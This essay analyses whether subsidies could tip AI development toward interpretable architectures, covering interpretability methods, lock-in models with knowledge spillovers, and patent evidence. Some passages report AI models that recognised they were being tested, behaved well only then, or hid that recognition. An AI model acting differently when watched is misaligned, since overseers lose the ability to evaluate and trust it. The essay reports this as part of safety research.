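This research is cumulative. Gao and colleagues needed about a day to work out each circuit by hand, whereas with the newer method nobody has to inspect individual weights. The method also works for weights that don't belong to any known circuit. But most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description, and the descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to use the method on frontier models once somebody finds readable units inside ordinary networks.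 If they succeed, work that began with interpretable architectures will also make opaque ones more attractive.

Post-hoc research has moved faster. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues) introduced the J-lens. It estimates how a model's activity at an intermediate layer affects what the model later writes, and so identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words. A later variant, the R-lens, is more faithful in the early layers.

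By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) had combined that improvement with one of their own. The original method averages over many positions in a text, some of which add a lot of noise. Their version sorts the activity into groups, fits a separate lens to each and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. J-lens users can switch to the new version without changing anything else, and the code is public.

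### Concept libraries and larger models

The concept library behind Steerling-8B describes text, so a developer could reuse it to train any language model, whereas an explanation of one network's weights is of little use for the next network. Madsen and colleagues found no existing library that was large enough, so they started from 6.6 million documents, which they split into 44 million passages for a language model to tag. They sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, and merged the rest into the final list.

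A second developer with access to the library could skip nearly all of this. With the model that applies the labels, labelling another set of documents should be much cheaper than starting again. This is strong evidence that interpretable AI has fixed costs worth sharing, but weaker evidence that the research is cumulative, because that would require somebody to build a better library or architecture from this one. If a company keeps its library private, only its own models benefit from reuse.

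Madsen and colleagues also report that their measures of interpretability improve as models use more computation. Larger models, for instance, predict the labelled concepts more accurately, and rely more on concepts and less on the unexplained remainder. This is encouraging, since the opposite result would have cast doubt on the whole approach. However, this is a return to computation, which a company could get by running the same design on more chips, without anyone learning anything new about interpretability.

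Larger training runs could help interpretable AI after a tipping subsidy. If interpretable models earned enough to pay for these runs, the larger models would be easier to read, which would attract more of the buyers who care about interpretability. But opaque models also improve with more computation, so larger runs would give interpretable AI an advantage only with those buyers.

### Automated explanations

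AI systems now write many of the explanations that people used to write. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns the original model's internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training the pair for closer reconstruction favours descriptions that contain more of the relevant information.

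Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods and released their code, along with trained versions for several open models.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, though. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, which criticizes the field's recent direction, objects that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given description, and that the describing model may invent thoughts the original model never had. Checking the descriptions takes work, so the cost of a reliable explanation has fallen less than the cost of a plausible one.

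Automation makes interpretability research more productive, but that doesn't show that the research has increasing returns, because much of the improvement comes from better general-purpose language models. A researcher who repeated a 2023 method with a 2026 model would probably get better explanations, even if nobody had worked on interpretability in between. The cost of an explanation can therefore fall every year even if past interpretability research isn't the cause.

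### Sparse autoencoders and changing priorities

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from the history of sparse autoencoders, which are post-hoc dictionaries of features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team made much slower progress than it could have.

The DeepMind team blames its measure of success, which was how well an autoencoder could reproduce the network's activity with only a few features active at a time. New designs kept improving on this measure, but nobody knew how much accuracy was needed or how a given level related to understanding. The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. It expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly wrong. Results were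 also poor for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. DeepMind then gave this research lower priority.

For at least a year, the field appeared to have increasing returns. Researchers extended each other's designs and their scores improved, but the designs didn't become much more useful for the tasks people cared about. A subsidy that rewarded a numerical standard of readability could create the same false appearance of increasing returns.

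Methods in this field seem to become less central more often than they disappear, and researchers still use sparse autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues find them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson described a new variant in *Circuits Updates* that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. Barez and colleagues trace the idea behind sparse autoencoders to 1990s research on sparse coding, which had nothing to do with language models.

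Even so, the field's main approach has changed often. Barez and colleagues describe a move from pictures of what individual neurons detect, around 2014, to probes, then attention maps, then circuits, and by 2024 to sparse autoencoders in models with billions of parameters. They now count six research orientations with different goals and assumptions. Some of this is healthy, because a young field should try many things. But research accumulates more slowly if a large part of the field adopts a new goal every few years.

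DeepMind's change of goal went beyond autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues gave up trying to achieve a nearly complete reverse-engineering of networks and turned to safety problems where they can measure progress on a concrete task. They don't rule out the more ambitious aim succeeding with enough time and money. Nanda has been more pessimistic elsewhere, telling Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

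Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team previously aimed mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components. It now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction.

This is weaker evidence against increasing returns than it might appear. Lindsey's reasons have a lot to do with urgency. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems, and Anthropic has had to investigate serious misbehaviour by its own models. Moving researchers to more urgent work doesn't show that their earlier research was failing. DeepMind's change is stronger evidence because disappointing results were part of the reason for it.

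Some critics think the new priorities will slow the accumulation of knowledge. One reader of Nanda and colleagues' post argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, and that researchers who need results within ten years will miss discoveries of that kind. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the related argument that judging research by performance on a task favours work that scores well over work that adds understanding.

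The critics may be right about the most ambitious research, but the autoencoder results are a good reason to test ideas early. If the leading companies now mostly want results within 18 months, a funder who supports slower foundational work is less likely to pay for something those companies would have done anyway.

### Disagreement about what to explain

Interpretability research can accumulate only if later researchers still find the earlier results useful. That is uncertain because the field hasn't agreed on the basic unit of explanation. It could be a neuron, a single weight, a circuit or a feature that an autoencoder finds. A catalogue of neurons, for example, is of limited use to someone who thinks circuits are the right unit.

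Superposition was the main reason for preferring features to neurons, since it would force researchers to separate overlapping concepts before studying them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues that he and others misread the original evidence. He helped find the best-known example, in which an image model seemed to spread the concept of a car across neurons for dogs. He now points out that no later part of the network recovers the car concept from those neurons, as it would have to if the network had stored the concept there.

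He also retrained the image model, InceptionV1, with architectural changes that other engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. In the new version, at least 99% were easy to interpret, though it was no larger and used the same amount of training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts rather than jumbled ones, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

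Language models have changed even more, by Cammarata's estimates. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons on its most generous measure. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of the signals that neurons send (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately) have one main job, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Some of the difference comes from better tools and some from a change in what counts as one job, and he warns against relying too much on the exact number. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same company, uses AI agents to describe neurons and test whether the descriptions predict when the neurons will fire.

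These results don't directly contradict the finding that hardly any weights in ordinary models are interpretable. A neuron combines many weights, so it can have a clear role even if none of them does. But the two groups would advise a funder differently, because there is less reason to pay for a network with readable individual weights if neurons in ordinary models are already readable.

If Cammarata is right, a lot of work on sparse autoencoders addressed the wrong problem, which counts against the premise that interpretability research has increasing returns. But he bases part of his alternative on a neglected section of a 2021 paper he worked on, so old results can become valuable again once somebody understands them better.

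This suggests that interpretability research may be short of concepts rather than results. The researcher who expects a market for tensor-transformers holds this view, and so does CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*. The essay starts from the idea that circuits compete and survive during training, a little like organisms. CarolusRenniusVitellius came to think that this idea skips the hard part, defining what a circuit is and where one ends and another begins.

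If progress depends on a missing concept, such as a good definition of a feature, returns may stay low for years and then rise suddenly. Doubling the number of people who label features won't produce that concept, though it might provide more material to test it on. A subsidy that paid only for larger versions of existing designs would then achieve little until somebody found the concept, and could run out before that happened. It would make sense to spend part of the money on theory and several competing approaches, even if this delayed better products.

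### When progress on opaque models competes with new architectures

Most of the cumulative progress so far is on post-hoc methods, which compete with interpretable architectures for the same cautious buyers.

Even simple interpretability tools can be valuable. Nanda and colleagues describe how Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour because the model recognised the tests and behaved well. Researchers found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to recognising the test, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They used this method on a finished frontier model, whereas a new architecture would have required Anthropic to train another one.

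The effect on a tipping subsidy could be large. In the earlier example, committed buyers accounted for 10% of spending, so the required subsidy multiple was at most 9. If post-hoc tools became good enough for half of these buyers, the remaining 5% would mean a required multiple of at most 19. The funder might then need a multiple more than twice as large, even though the interpretable models had not changed.

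But some post-hoc research helps both kinds of model. The developers of ParityTransformers and Steerling-8B could use better automated explanations of the parts that people still can't read. The method for describing weights succeeded about six times as often in Drori's sparse model as in its ordinary counterpart. If that pattern holds for other methods, automation will make interpretable architectures more valuable by letting people read more of them. A funder should favor tools that work better on interpretable models over tools that work equally well on any network.

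The growing pool of trained people isn't tied to one technology either. Nanda and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have skills and tools that transfer well to other safety problems. This is good for safety, but someone who learns to analyse sparse transformers at a funder's expense can then take a better-paid job analysing opaque ones.

### Judging each source of returns

| Source of returns | Evidence for post-hoc methods | Evidence for interpretable architectures |
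|---|---|---|
| Cumulative research | Moderate: people extend tools quickly but often change goals | Weak: one clear line of work, on sparse models |
| Fixed costs | Strong: one company's tools and code serve many others | Strong for concept libraries, if developers share them |
| Learning by doing | Moderate: companies use the methods on models they release | Very weak: there are few full-size models to learn from |
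| People and tools | Strong | Weak: most of the people and tools can serve opaque models too |

The third premise is therefore plausible for interpretable architectures in its weak form, that κ is above zero, which is enough for tipping at ε = 3. If buyers were reluctant to switch, the argument would need κ to be close to 1, and nobody has shown that it is. Nobody has shown that κ is as high for interpretable architectures as for opaque models, either.

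To measure κ, a funder could give two teams the same budget, time and AI assistants. One team would try to improve an early interpretable design, and the other would work on the latest version. Both would aim to reduce the computation needed for a fixed level of performance, while outsiders checked that they could still predict each model's failures from its readable parts.

Suppose the latest design is twice as efficient as the early one, so the teams start from a quality of 2 and 1. After six months, the team with the early design has reached 1.2 and the other has reached 2.3. The later design has gained 0.3 rather than 0.2, or 1.5 times as much, from the same effort. Then

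$$\kappa=\frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 2}\approx 0.58$$

This would be well above the threshold at ε = 3 but well below it at ε = 1.1. The funder would also have to run the experiment on opaque designs, because a κ of 0.58 is much less reassuring if opaque designs have a κ of 0.9.

The hard part is stopping the team with the early design from using ideas it already knows from later papers. One possible solution is to use AI agents for both teams. They could all be copies of a model trained before those papers appeared, with only one team allowed to read them. The agents might not do research quite as people do, but the experiment would be cheap to repeat with different designs, which matters because a single pair of designs would give a very noisy estimate.

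## Knowledge spillovers between opaque and interpretable AI

In the basic tipping model, a technology advances only through research on that technology. In practice, a team building an interpretable model starts with much of what others have learned about opaque ones. The argument's fourth premise is that such borrowing is limited, so interpretable AI can fall permanently behind unless a subsidy pushes it past a threshold. This premise is doubtful for concept-layer models like Steerling-8B, which are mostly ordinary transformers, but more plausible for weight-sparse models.

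### How borrowing helps the lagging technology

Donald adds *knowledge spillovers* to the tipping model, so progress in one technology makes research on the other more productive. For example, the Bell Labs researchers who invented the modern solar cell used earlier semiconductor research on silicon, and new geothermal methods depend on drilling techniques from the oil and gas industry.

The total strength of the spillovers, Φ, is the sum of two numbers:

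$$\Phi=\varphi_{cd}+\varphi_{dc}$$

If opaque AI improves by 1% while interpretable AI is unchanged, research on interpretable AI becomes about $\varphi_{cd}$% more productive. The same improvement in interpretable AI, with opaque AI unchanged, makes research on opaque AI about $\varphi_{dc}$% more productive.

Spillovers in both directions help the field that is behind. While interpretable AI is behind, its researchers can find many ideas in opaque AI that they haven't used yet. If opaque AI researchers depend on interpretable AI for some of their ideas, they progress more slowly because that field is less advanced.

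Donald also assumes that each extra researcher in a technology achieves less than the one before. Research output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power h, the research-returns exponent. With h = 0.5, the value he uses, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. Because the first few researchers in a technology achieve a lot, some work on the lagging one even without a subsidy. In the 2012 model, by contrast, researchers usually all choose the same technology.

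Donald's paper uses σ instead of ε for the elasticity of substitution, and η instead of h. In the 2012 paper, η is a researcher's chance of success.

Suppose again that opaque AI is twice as productive as interpretable AI, with ε = 3 and α = 1/3. A discovery in interpretable AI then earns only 40% as much as one in opaque AI because its market is smaller. If Φ is 1/3, borrowing makes interpretable research $2^{1/3}$, or 1.26, times as productive as opaque research with the same number of people. The reward for interpretable research is therefore 0.40 × 1.26, or about half the reward for opaque research.

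Researchers divide between the two fields until one more person would earn the same in either. With h = 0.5, one researcher works on interpretable AI for every four on opaque AI. A quarter as many researchers make half as much progress, and borrowing multiplies this by 1.26. Interpretable AI therefore improves at 63% of the pace of opaque AI, and the gap widens.

If Φ is 1, borrowing doubles the productivity of interpretable research. The same steps then give about 0.63 researchers on interpretable AI for each one on opaque AI. Interpretable AI improves 1.6 times as fast as opaque AI, so it catches up without a subsidy.

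For any values of the parameters, the growth rate of interpretable AI relative to that of opaque AI is

$$\frac{g_c}{g_d}=\left[S^{h}\,G^{\Phi-h(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-h}}$$

Without a subsidy, S is 1, so the laggard falls further behind if the exponent of G is negative. That is Donald's condition for lock-in:

$$\Phi<h(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)$$

The right-hand side is the *lock-in bound*. With h = 0.5 and α = 1/3, it is 1/3 at ε = 2, 2/3 at ε = 3 and 3 at ε = 10. When buyers switch more easily, the leader's larger market is a bigger advantage, so offsetting it takes more borrowing.

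Donald measures spillover in each direction as a share of the ideas that researchers use, so neither share can exceed 1 and Φ can't exceed 2. Therefore, if ε is above 7, no amount of spillover prevents lock-in at these values of h and α.

### The subsidy needed below the lock-in bound

A subsidy narrows the gap if it makes interpretable AI improve faster than opaque AI. Setting the two growth rates equal gives the largest gap that a subsidy multiple of S can start to close, assuming that the interpretable technology has no lasting cost disadvantage:

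$$G_{\max}=S^{\frac{h}{h(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)-\Phi}}$$

If Φ is zero, h cancels and this becomes the formula for the model without spillovers. As Φ approaches the lock-in bound, the denominator approaches zero and the largest gap grows without limit. With h = 0.5, α = 1/3 and ε = 3:

| Spillovers, Φ | Largest gap that S = 2 can overcome | S needed for a gap of 2 | S needed for a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
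| 0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 1/3 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 180 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

A funder who ignored spillovers could therefore pay far too much. But the figure of 180 isn't as good as it looks, because a subsidy close to the minimum works very slowly. With Φ = 0.6, S = 2 and a gap of 100, interpretable AI would improve only about 8% faster than opaque AI, so the funder would have to keep paying for a long time or increase the subsidy.

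Spillovers help interpretable AI catch up with opaque AI, but they are less helpful if interpretable AI has a lasting cost ratio, R, above 1. Interpretable AI then has to get ahead before the subsidy can end, and once it is ahead, developers of opaque models can borrow from it, which makes the lead harder to keep. At R = 2, the required lead rises from 1.4 without spillovers to 2 at Φ = 1/3 and 32 at Φ = 0.6.

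### Fast change or large change

When spillovers are above the lock-in bound, there is no tipping threshold, because whichever technology is behind catches up. If neither has a lasting cost advantage, they end up equally productive. A permanent subsidy can keep interpretable AI ahead in the long run, but opaque AI catches up again if the subsidy ends.

The size of the lead that a permanent subsidy produces is

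$$\frac{A_c}{A_d}=S^{\frac{h}{\Phi-h(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}}$$

Stronger spillovers make this lead smaller, since the developers of opaque models can borrow more. But they also make the transition faster. Donald measures its speed by the fraction of the remaining distance to the long-run position that is left after each year:

$$J=\frac{1-h-g\,\Phi}{1-h-g\,h(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}$$

Here $g$ is the long-run yearly growth rate of both technologies. If J is 0.99, the economy covers 1% of the remaining distance each year, so it takes about 69 years to get halfway. If J exceeds 1, the technologies move further apart, which is lock-in again.

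The table shows what happens if a funder doubles the reward for interpretable research permanently, with $g$ = 2% and the other values as before:

| Spillovers, Φ | Long-run lead of interpretable AI | Years to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13-fold | 126 |
| 1 | 2.8-fold | 50 |
| 1.5 | 1.5-fold | 20 |

A subsidy can therefore produce a small lead quickly, but a large one takes time. Donald shows that this trade-off exists in a wide class of economic models. Whatever makes an economy slow to leave its starting point also increases the eventual effect of a lasting push.

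The times in the table are much too long for AI. They are roughly inversely proportional to growth, so if both kinds of AI improved 25 times as fast, getting halfway would take about two years at Φ = 1 and five years at Φ = 0.8. After a subsidy ended, its effect would fade at the same rate. A temporary effect might still satisfy someone who worries mainly about the next decade.

### Learning by doing and ideas that get harder to find

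In Donald's model, learning by doing can greatly strengthen lock-in, because it favours whichever technology already sells more. If a 1% rise in a technology's output, relative to the size of the economy, makes research on it 1% more productive, the model behaves as if the elasticity of substitution ε were $(1+1/h)$ times as high. With h = 0.5, an ε of 3 acts like an ε of 9, and the lock-in bound rises from 2/3 to about 2.7. Since Φ can't exceed 2, the leader is certain to lock in. Even if the same rise in output makes research only 0.1% more productive, the bound rises to 0.87.

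AI companies probably learn a lot from running a popular product. They see where their models fail, what customers ask for and which methods save money at scale. For now, nearly all of that experience comes from opaque models. Interpretable AI would benefit from this kind of learning only after interpretable models had won a large share of the market. Donald finds that the best policy in this case also subsidises production, because companies don't earn the full value of what others learn from their experience. For AI, that would mean paying people to use interpretable models as well as paying researchers to improve them.

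By contrast, lock-in weakens if ideas get harder to find, because the leader has already used up more of the easy ones. Let ζ be the percentage by which research becomes less productive when both technologies advance by 1%. Donald shows that ζ simply adds to the spillovers, so lock-in now requires

$$\Phi+\zeta<h(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)$$

This connects the fourth premise to the third. In the previous section's notation, ζ is 1 − κ, where κ measures how strongly research builds on its own past. The hypothetical experiment there gave κ = 0.58, so ζ = 0.42. If both kinds of AI had that value and Φ were 1/3, ζ + Φ would be about 0.75. That is above the bound of 2/3 at ε = 3, so there would be no lock-in, although neither effect alone would be enough to prevent it.

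The benefit depends on the easy ideas being different for the two technologies, or at least still being available to the less advanced one. If researchers use up the easy ideas for training neural networks in general, developers of interpretable models will have none of those left to discover either.

### Evidence from cars and power stations

Donald uses citations in US patents to estimate spillovers. He sorts the patents into clean and dirty transport, clean and dirty electricity generation, and everything else. He measures the strength of the spillover from dirty to clean transport as the share of citations in clean transport patents that are to dirty transport patents.

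A citation doesn't prove that anyone used the cited idea, so he also checks whether the estimates predict innovation. For a given amount of research spending, technologies produce more patents when the fields they cite have advanced further. To rule out another cause that affects several fields at once, he repeats the test using only the innovation he can attribute to differences in state taxes on research, and gets a similar result.

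Electric and petrol cars are similar machines, so their engineers cite each other fairly often. Solar panels and coal plants have little in common, and clean electricity patents cite technologies outside energy more heavily. Interpretable and opaque language models are surely closer to the case of cars.

With these spillovers, the model matches the shift toward clean technologies in the 2010s reasonably well, although Donald didn't choose its parameters to fit that shift. Hybrid and electric vehicles rose from 2.4% to 9.8% of new light vehicles in the US, while non-fossil sources rose from 30.1% to 39% of electricity generation. Without the spillovers, the model wrongly predicts that the dirty technologies would have become more entrenched.

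Donald simulates the reform described earlier, with its $51 carbon price and clean innovation subsidy, at three levels of spillovers:

| Spillovers | Long-run gain in clean technology relative to dirty, transport | Same for electricity | Years to get halfway, transport | Same for electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No gain | Complete switch to clean | Undefined | Undefined |
| As estimated | 2.5-fold | 2.7-fold | 83 | 97 |
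| Doubled | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 18 | 22 |

Without spillovers, the policy tips electricity toward clean technology but fails in transport, where clean technology starts further behind. The policy works in both industries when there are spillovers, but slowly.

The best subsidies also differ greatly. Donald expresses them as a percentage of the *common innovation wedge*, his name for the gap between private and social returns that all technologies share. The gap arises because an inventor earns only part of an invention's value, and only for a limited time, while society keeps benefiting. A subsidy of 100% of the wedge corrects for this gap without favoring the technology over others.

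Without spillovers, the best subsidy for clean electricity starts at 210.4% of the wedge, compared with 347.5% for transport. With spillovers and a full carbon price, the best subsidy for electricity averages 66% over the first century, compared with 38.4% for transport. So clean research should get less support than research on a typical technology, because it produces relatively few ideas that researchers in other fields can use.

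Those lower figures depend on the carbon price, which already penalises pollution. Without one, the best clean subsidies start higher by about 20 to 30% of the wedge and rise rapidly after the first century. This is probably the better comparison for AI, since developers face no similar charge for the risks that opaque models create. A subsidy is a poor substitute for such a charge, because in Donald's simulation without a carbon price, making clean transport 1% more productive cuts total emissions by only about 0.25%, partly because the economy grows and uses more energy.

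The US energy economy is also close to lock-in. According to Donald, it would lock in if spillovers fell to about 60% of their estimated strength, or if the elasticity of substitution rose from his value of 1.86 to 2.43. In the simpler formula with two technologies, both thresholds correspond to a Φ of about 0.43.

If spillovers between interpretable and opaque AI were as strong as in energy, there would be no lock-in at ε = 2, but there would be at ε = 3. Doubling the reward for interpretable research could then overcome a gap of about 4.3, compared with 1.7 without spillovers. Anyone who cites the energy results as evidence against lock-in in AI is therefore also assuming something about how readily AI customers switch.

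### What interpretable AI takes from opaque AI

An interpretable model can reuse much of the work done on opaque models. Steerling-8B, for example, is an ordinary transformer beneath its small concept layer. Madsen and colleagues also used *key-value caching*, which stores earlier calculations instead of repeating them for every new token. They predicted the full-size model's performance with a formula other researchers had developed for opaque models.

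Some borrowed methods even make the model easier to interpret. Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens, an approach that earlier work developed for ordinary language models. This training teaches the model to handle missing words, so a person can hide a word in the input and see how the output changes without using a kind of input that was absent from training. Madsen and colleagues use this method to trace an answer back to particular words.

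Opaque models also do some of the work of building interpretable ones, such as tagging text for the concept library, and these jobs get cheaper as the models improve. Engineers who care only about performance sometimes make a network more readable by accident, as happened with the architectural changes that Cammarata applied to an old image model. An interpretability researcher could use those changes without having to discover them.

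The most interpretable designs seem to benefit least from progress in opaque AI. A new chip that multiplies blocks of numbers twice as fast makes opaque models cheaper but does little for weight-sparse ones, because their nonzero weights are scattered. The chip therefore widens the cost gap between the two.

Secrecy also limits spillovers, because a start-up can copy a published training method but not one that a leading company keeps secret. That company could use its secret methods in both opaque and interpretable models, so spillovers would be stronger if established AI companies developed interpretable models themselves. A funder could also increase spillovers by paying companies to share their training methods with outside teams.

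### What opaque AI takes from interpretability

The best-documented example of a spillover in the other direction starts with *induction heads*, small mechanisms that researchers found inside transformers. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the score of "Dalloway" as the next word. In 2022, Anthropic researchers argued in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, on evidence they described as circumstantial, that such heads might be the main source of a model's ability to learn from examples in its input.

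Later that year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) drew on this work to develop H3, a language model architecture that replaces most or all of the attention steps. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. With H3's replacement, the computation only slightly more than doubles.

The H3 researchers used an explanation of how opaque models work to design tests for new ones. To find out what a replacement for attention had to do, they trained small two-layer models on artificial tasks. In one, an induction task, the model had to remember which token had followed a special marker and produce it when the marker appeared again. In another, it had to learn pairs of tokens from the input and recall the second when given the first.

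When interpretability researchers discussed H3, some worried that their work was speeding up AI overall. Others replied that few such ideas had lasted as models grew, and that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks fail at scale. H3 shows that interpretability research can influence the design of opaque models, but one example is weak evidence of how often it does.

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) provides broader evidence. It covers 185,384 papers, consisting of papers from two major language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023 and every paper that they cited or that cited them. Papers on interpretability and analysis received most of their citations from other areas. The most-cited of them strongly influenced papers in those areas, and over a third of those influenced papers proposed new methods, including ways to choose better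 examples for a model's input or to reduce social bias.

The influence on the most important work was weaker. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability and analysis, 28 showed no strong influence from any paper in that field. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the leading papers acknowledge the field's findings but probably aren't driven by them.

They also surveyed 138 people in the field. Among those who didn't work on interpretability or analysis, 60% said it gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been possible without it, but slower. Respondents considered it least important for engineering large language models, where 31% called it unimportant. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did, so the favourable answers are less likely to have come only from loyalty to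 the field.

These results probably overstate the spillover that matters here. Mosbach and colleagues' category includes studies of how models behave as well as what happens inside them, and nearly all the examples concern opaque models analysed after training. H3 also came from post-hoc research. There is much less evidence that interpretable architectures have improved opaque ones, so $\varphi_{dc}$ is probably small.

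Donald's model also leaves out part of what happened with H3. It treats spillovers as shares, so opaque AI researchers who take more ideas from interpretability must take fewer from their own field. H3's developers got an extra idea without giving up any others. Such findings make opaque AI improve faster and could widen the gap, even though in the model they help the laggard.

### Measuring the spillovers

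A researcher could apply Donald's method to AI papers instead of patents. Suppose that 55% of the references in papers on interpretable architectures are to work on opaque models, and 1% of the references in papers on opaque models are to work on interpretable architectures. Φ would then be 0.56, which is below the lock-in bound at ε = 3 but well above it at ε = 2.

That estimate would probably be too high if it counted every reference, because almost any paper on language models cites the original transformer paper, whether or not it uses anything from it. Mosbach and colleagues' data separate background citations from those that use a method, and other fields cite the leading interpretability papers mostly as background. Counting only method citations would be closer to what the model needs, but it would still miss unpublished work, which may be where much of the progress on frontier models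 happens.

Code gives a more direct record of what people use. A researcher could track how long it takes for an improvement in the software for opaque models, such as a faster version of attention, to appear in the code for interpretable ones. Spillovers are probably strong if most improvements arrive within weeks, and weaker if developers have to rewrite each one or can't use it at all. The share of code two projects have in common is less informative, because a small piece of original code can account for most of the extra cost.

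An experiment could estimate $\varphi_{cd}$ itself. Two teams would start with the same interpretable design and the same budget, but one would know only the methods for opaque models from two years ago, while the other could use the latest ones. Suppose that opaque models became twice as efficient in those two years, and that the team with the newer methods improves its design 1.3 times as fast. Then

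$$\varphi_{cd}=\frac{\ln 1.3}{\ln 2}\approx 0.38$$

The teams would have to work on several designs, because the answer could be very different for a concept layer than for a sparse network.

### Whether interpretable AI is locked out

Φ is most likely to be high for models that add a readable layer to an ordinary transformer, because their developers can adopt improvements to the transformer with little extra work. Most of these models' progress could then come from opaque AI, which would put Φ above 2/3 and rule out lock-in at ε = 3. Each new transformer may need a new concept layer and more tuning, and Guide Labs' trouble with its training schedule suggests this isn't trivial. That would delay the borrowing but probably not prevent it.

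If this is right, a temporary subsidy can't permanently tip research towards concept-layer models, because there is no threshold for it to cross, but it could help them catch up sooner. If they remained unpopular after catching up, the likely reasons would be a lasting cost or a lack of interested customers, and changing that would require permanent support or regulation.

Φ is probably lower for weight-sparse models, because much of what makes opaque models cheap doesn't work for them. Lock-in is therefore more likely, and a temporary subsidy could in principle have a permanent effect. But these models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and research may never remove some of that extra computation, so they would be the hardest designs to tip.

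## What past subsidies did to the direction of research

The tipping formulas assume that researchers move to subsidised technologies, and that they stay after the subsidies end if the technology has become good enough. Studies of cars and solar panels give good evidence for the first assumption. The second is almost untested, because in most of these cases the subsidies never fully stopped. A four-year explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, did end in 2021, but it was probably far too small to tip the direction of research.

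### Fuel prices and car patents

A petrol tax works much like a subsidy for electric cars, because it makes petrol cars more expensive to use. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tests whether carmakers change what they research when fuel prices change. It counts the patents of 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005, classing patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, it includes only those patented in the United States, Europe and Japan.

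The price of oil is much the same everywhere, so a rise in clean patents after an oil shock could be due to something else that happened that year. But fuel taxes differ between countries, and carmakers differ in where they sell, so a Japanese tax rise matters more to Toyota than to General Motors. The researchers calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, giving more weight to countries where it had patented heavily before 1986. They then compared how firms' patenting changed as these prices diverged.

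| A 1% increase in | Change in new clean patents | Change in new dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| The fuel price the firm faces | +0.97% | −0.57% |
| The firm's own past clean patents | +0.31% | None detected |
| The firm's own past dirty patents | +0.14% | +0.56% |
| Other firms' clean patents where its inventors work | +0.27% | −0.09% |
| Other firms' dirty patents where its inventors work | −0.17% | +0.15% |

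A 10% higher fuel price goes with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones, so firms cut back on dirty research as well as adding clean projects. Higher electricity prices had the opposite effect, which suggests that firms were responding to the running costs of each kind of car rather than to a general worry about the climate.

The other rows of the table measure how a firm's past research affects its later research. A firm with more dirty patents goes on to file more dirty patents, and the same is true of clean ones. Experience with combustion engines also helps a little with clean research, but its effect on dirty research is four times as large.

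This shows that history matters, but lock-in requires new patents to favor the leader at least as strongly as past patents do. Suppose dirty technology has twice as many past patents as clean technology, and everything else is equal. Its relative lead grows only if the industry files more than twice as many new dirty patents as clean ones. Adding up the effects in the table gives about 1.7 new dirty patents for each clean one, so the lead would slowly shrink.

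However, an alternative statistical method in the same paper gives much larger effects of past patents and a ratio of about 2.7, at which the gap would grow without limit. Aghion and colleagues suspect that this method counts lasting differences between firms as effects of their past patents. It also fits the actual number of patents less well in later years. The paper's preferred version is probably closer to the truth, and it agrees with Donald's finding that clean transport isn't locked out. But a funder would want to know whether the ratio is above or below 2, and even this careful study of a large industry leaves some doubt.

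The researchers also simulated when clean technology's total stock of patents would catch up. If fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, this would happen well after 2030. With a permanent 10% price increase, it would still happen after 2030. With a 40% increase, it would happen in 2020, 15 years after the price rise.

At first, a 40% price increase raises the number of clean patents per dirty patent by only about half. Clean technology does the rest of its catching up as firms build on their own and one another's clean patents. When the researchers switched off this accumulation in the simulation, the gap between clean and dirty technology was narrower without a price rise, but a price rise also had much less effect. This matches the tipping argument's prediction that the process protecting the leading technology also amplifies the effect of a push against it.

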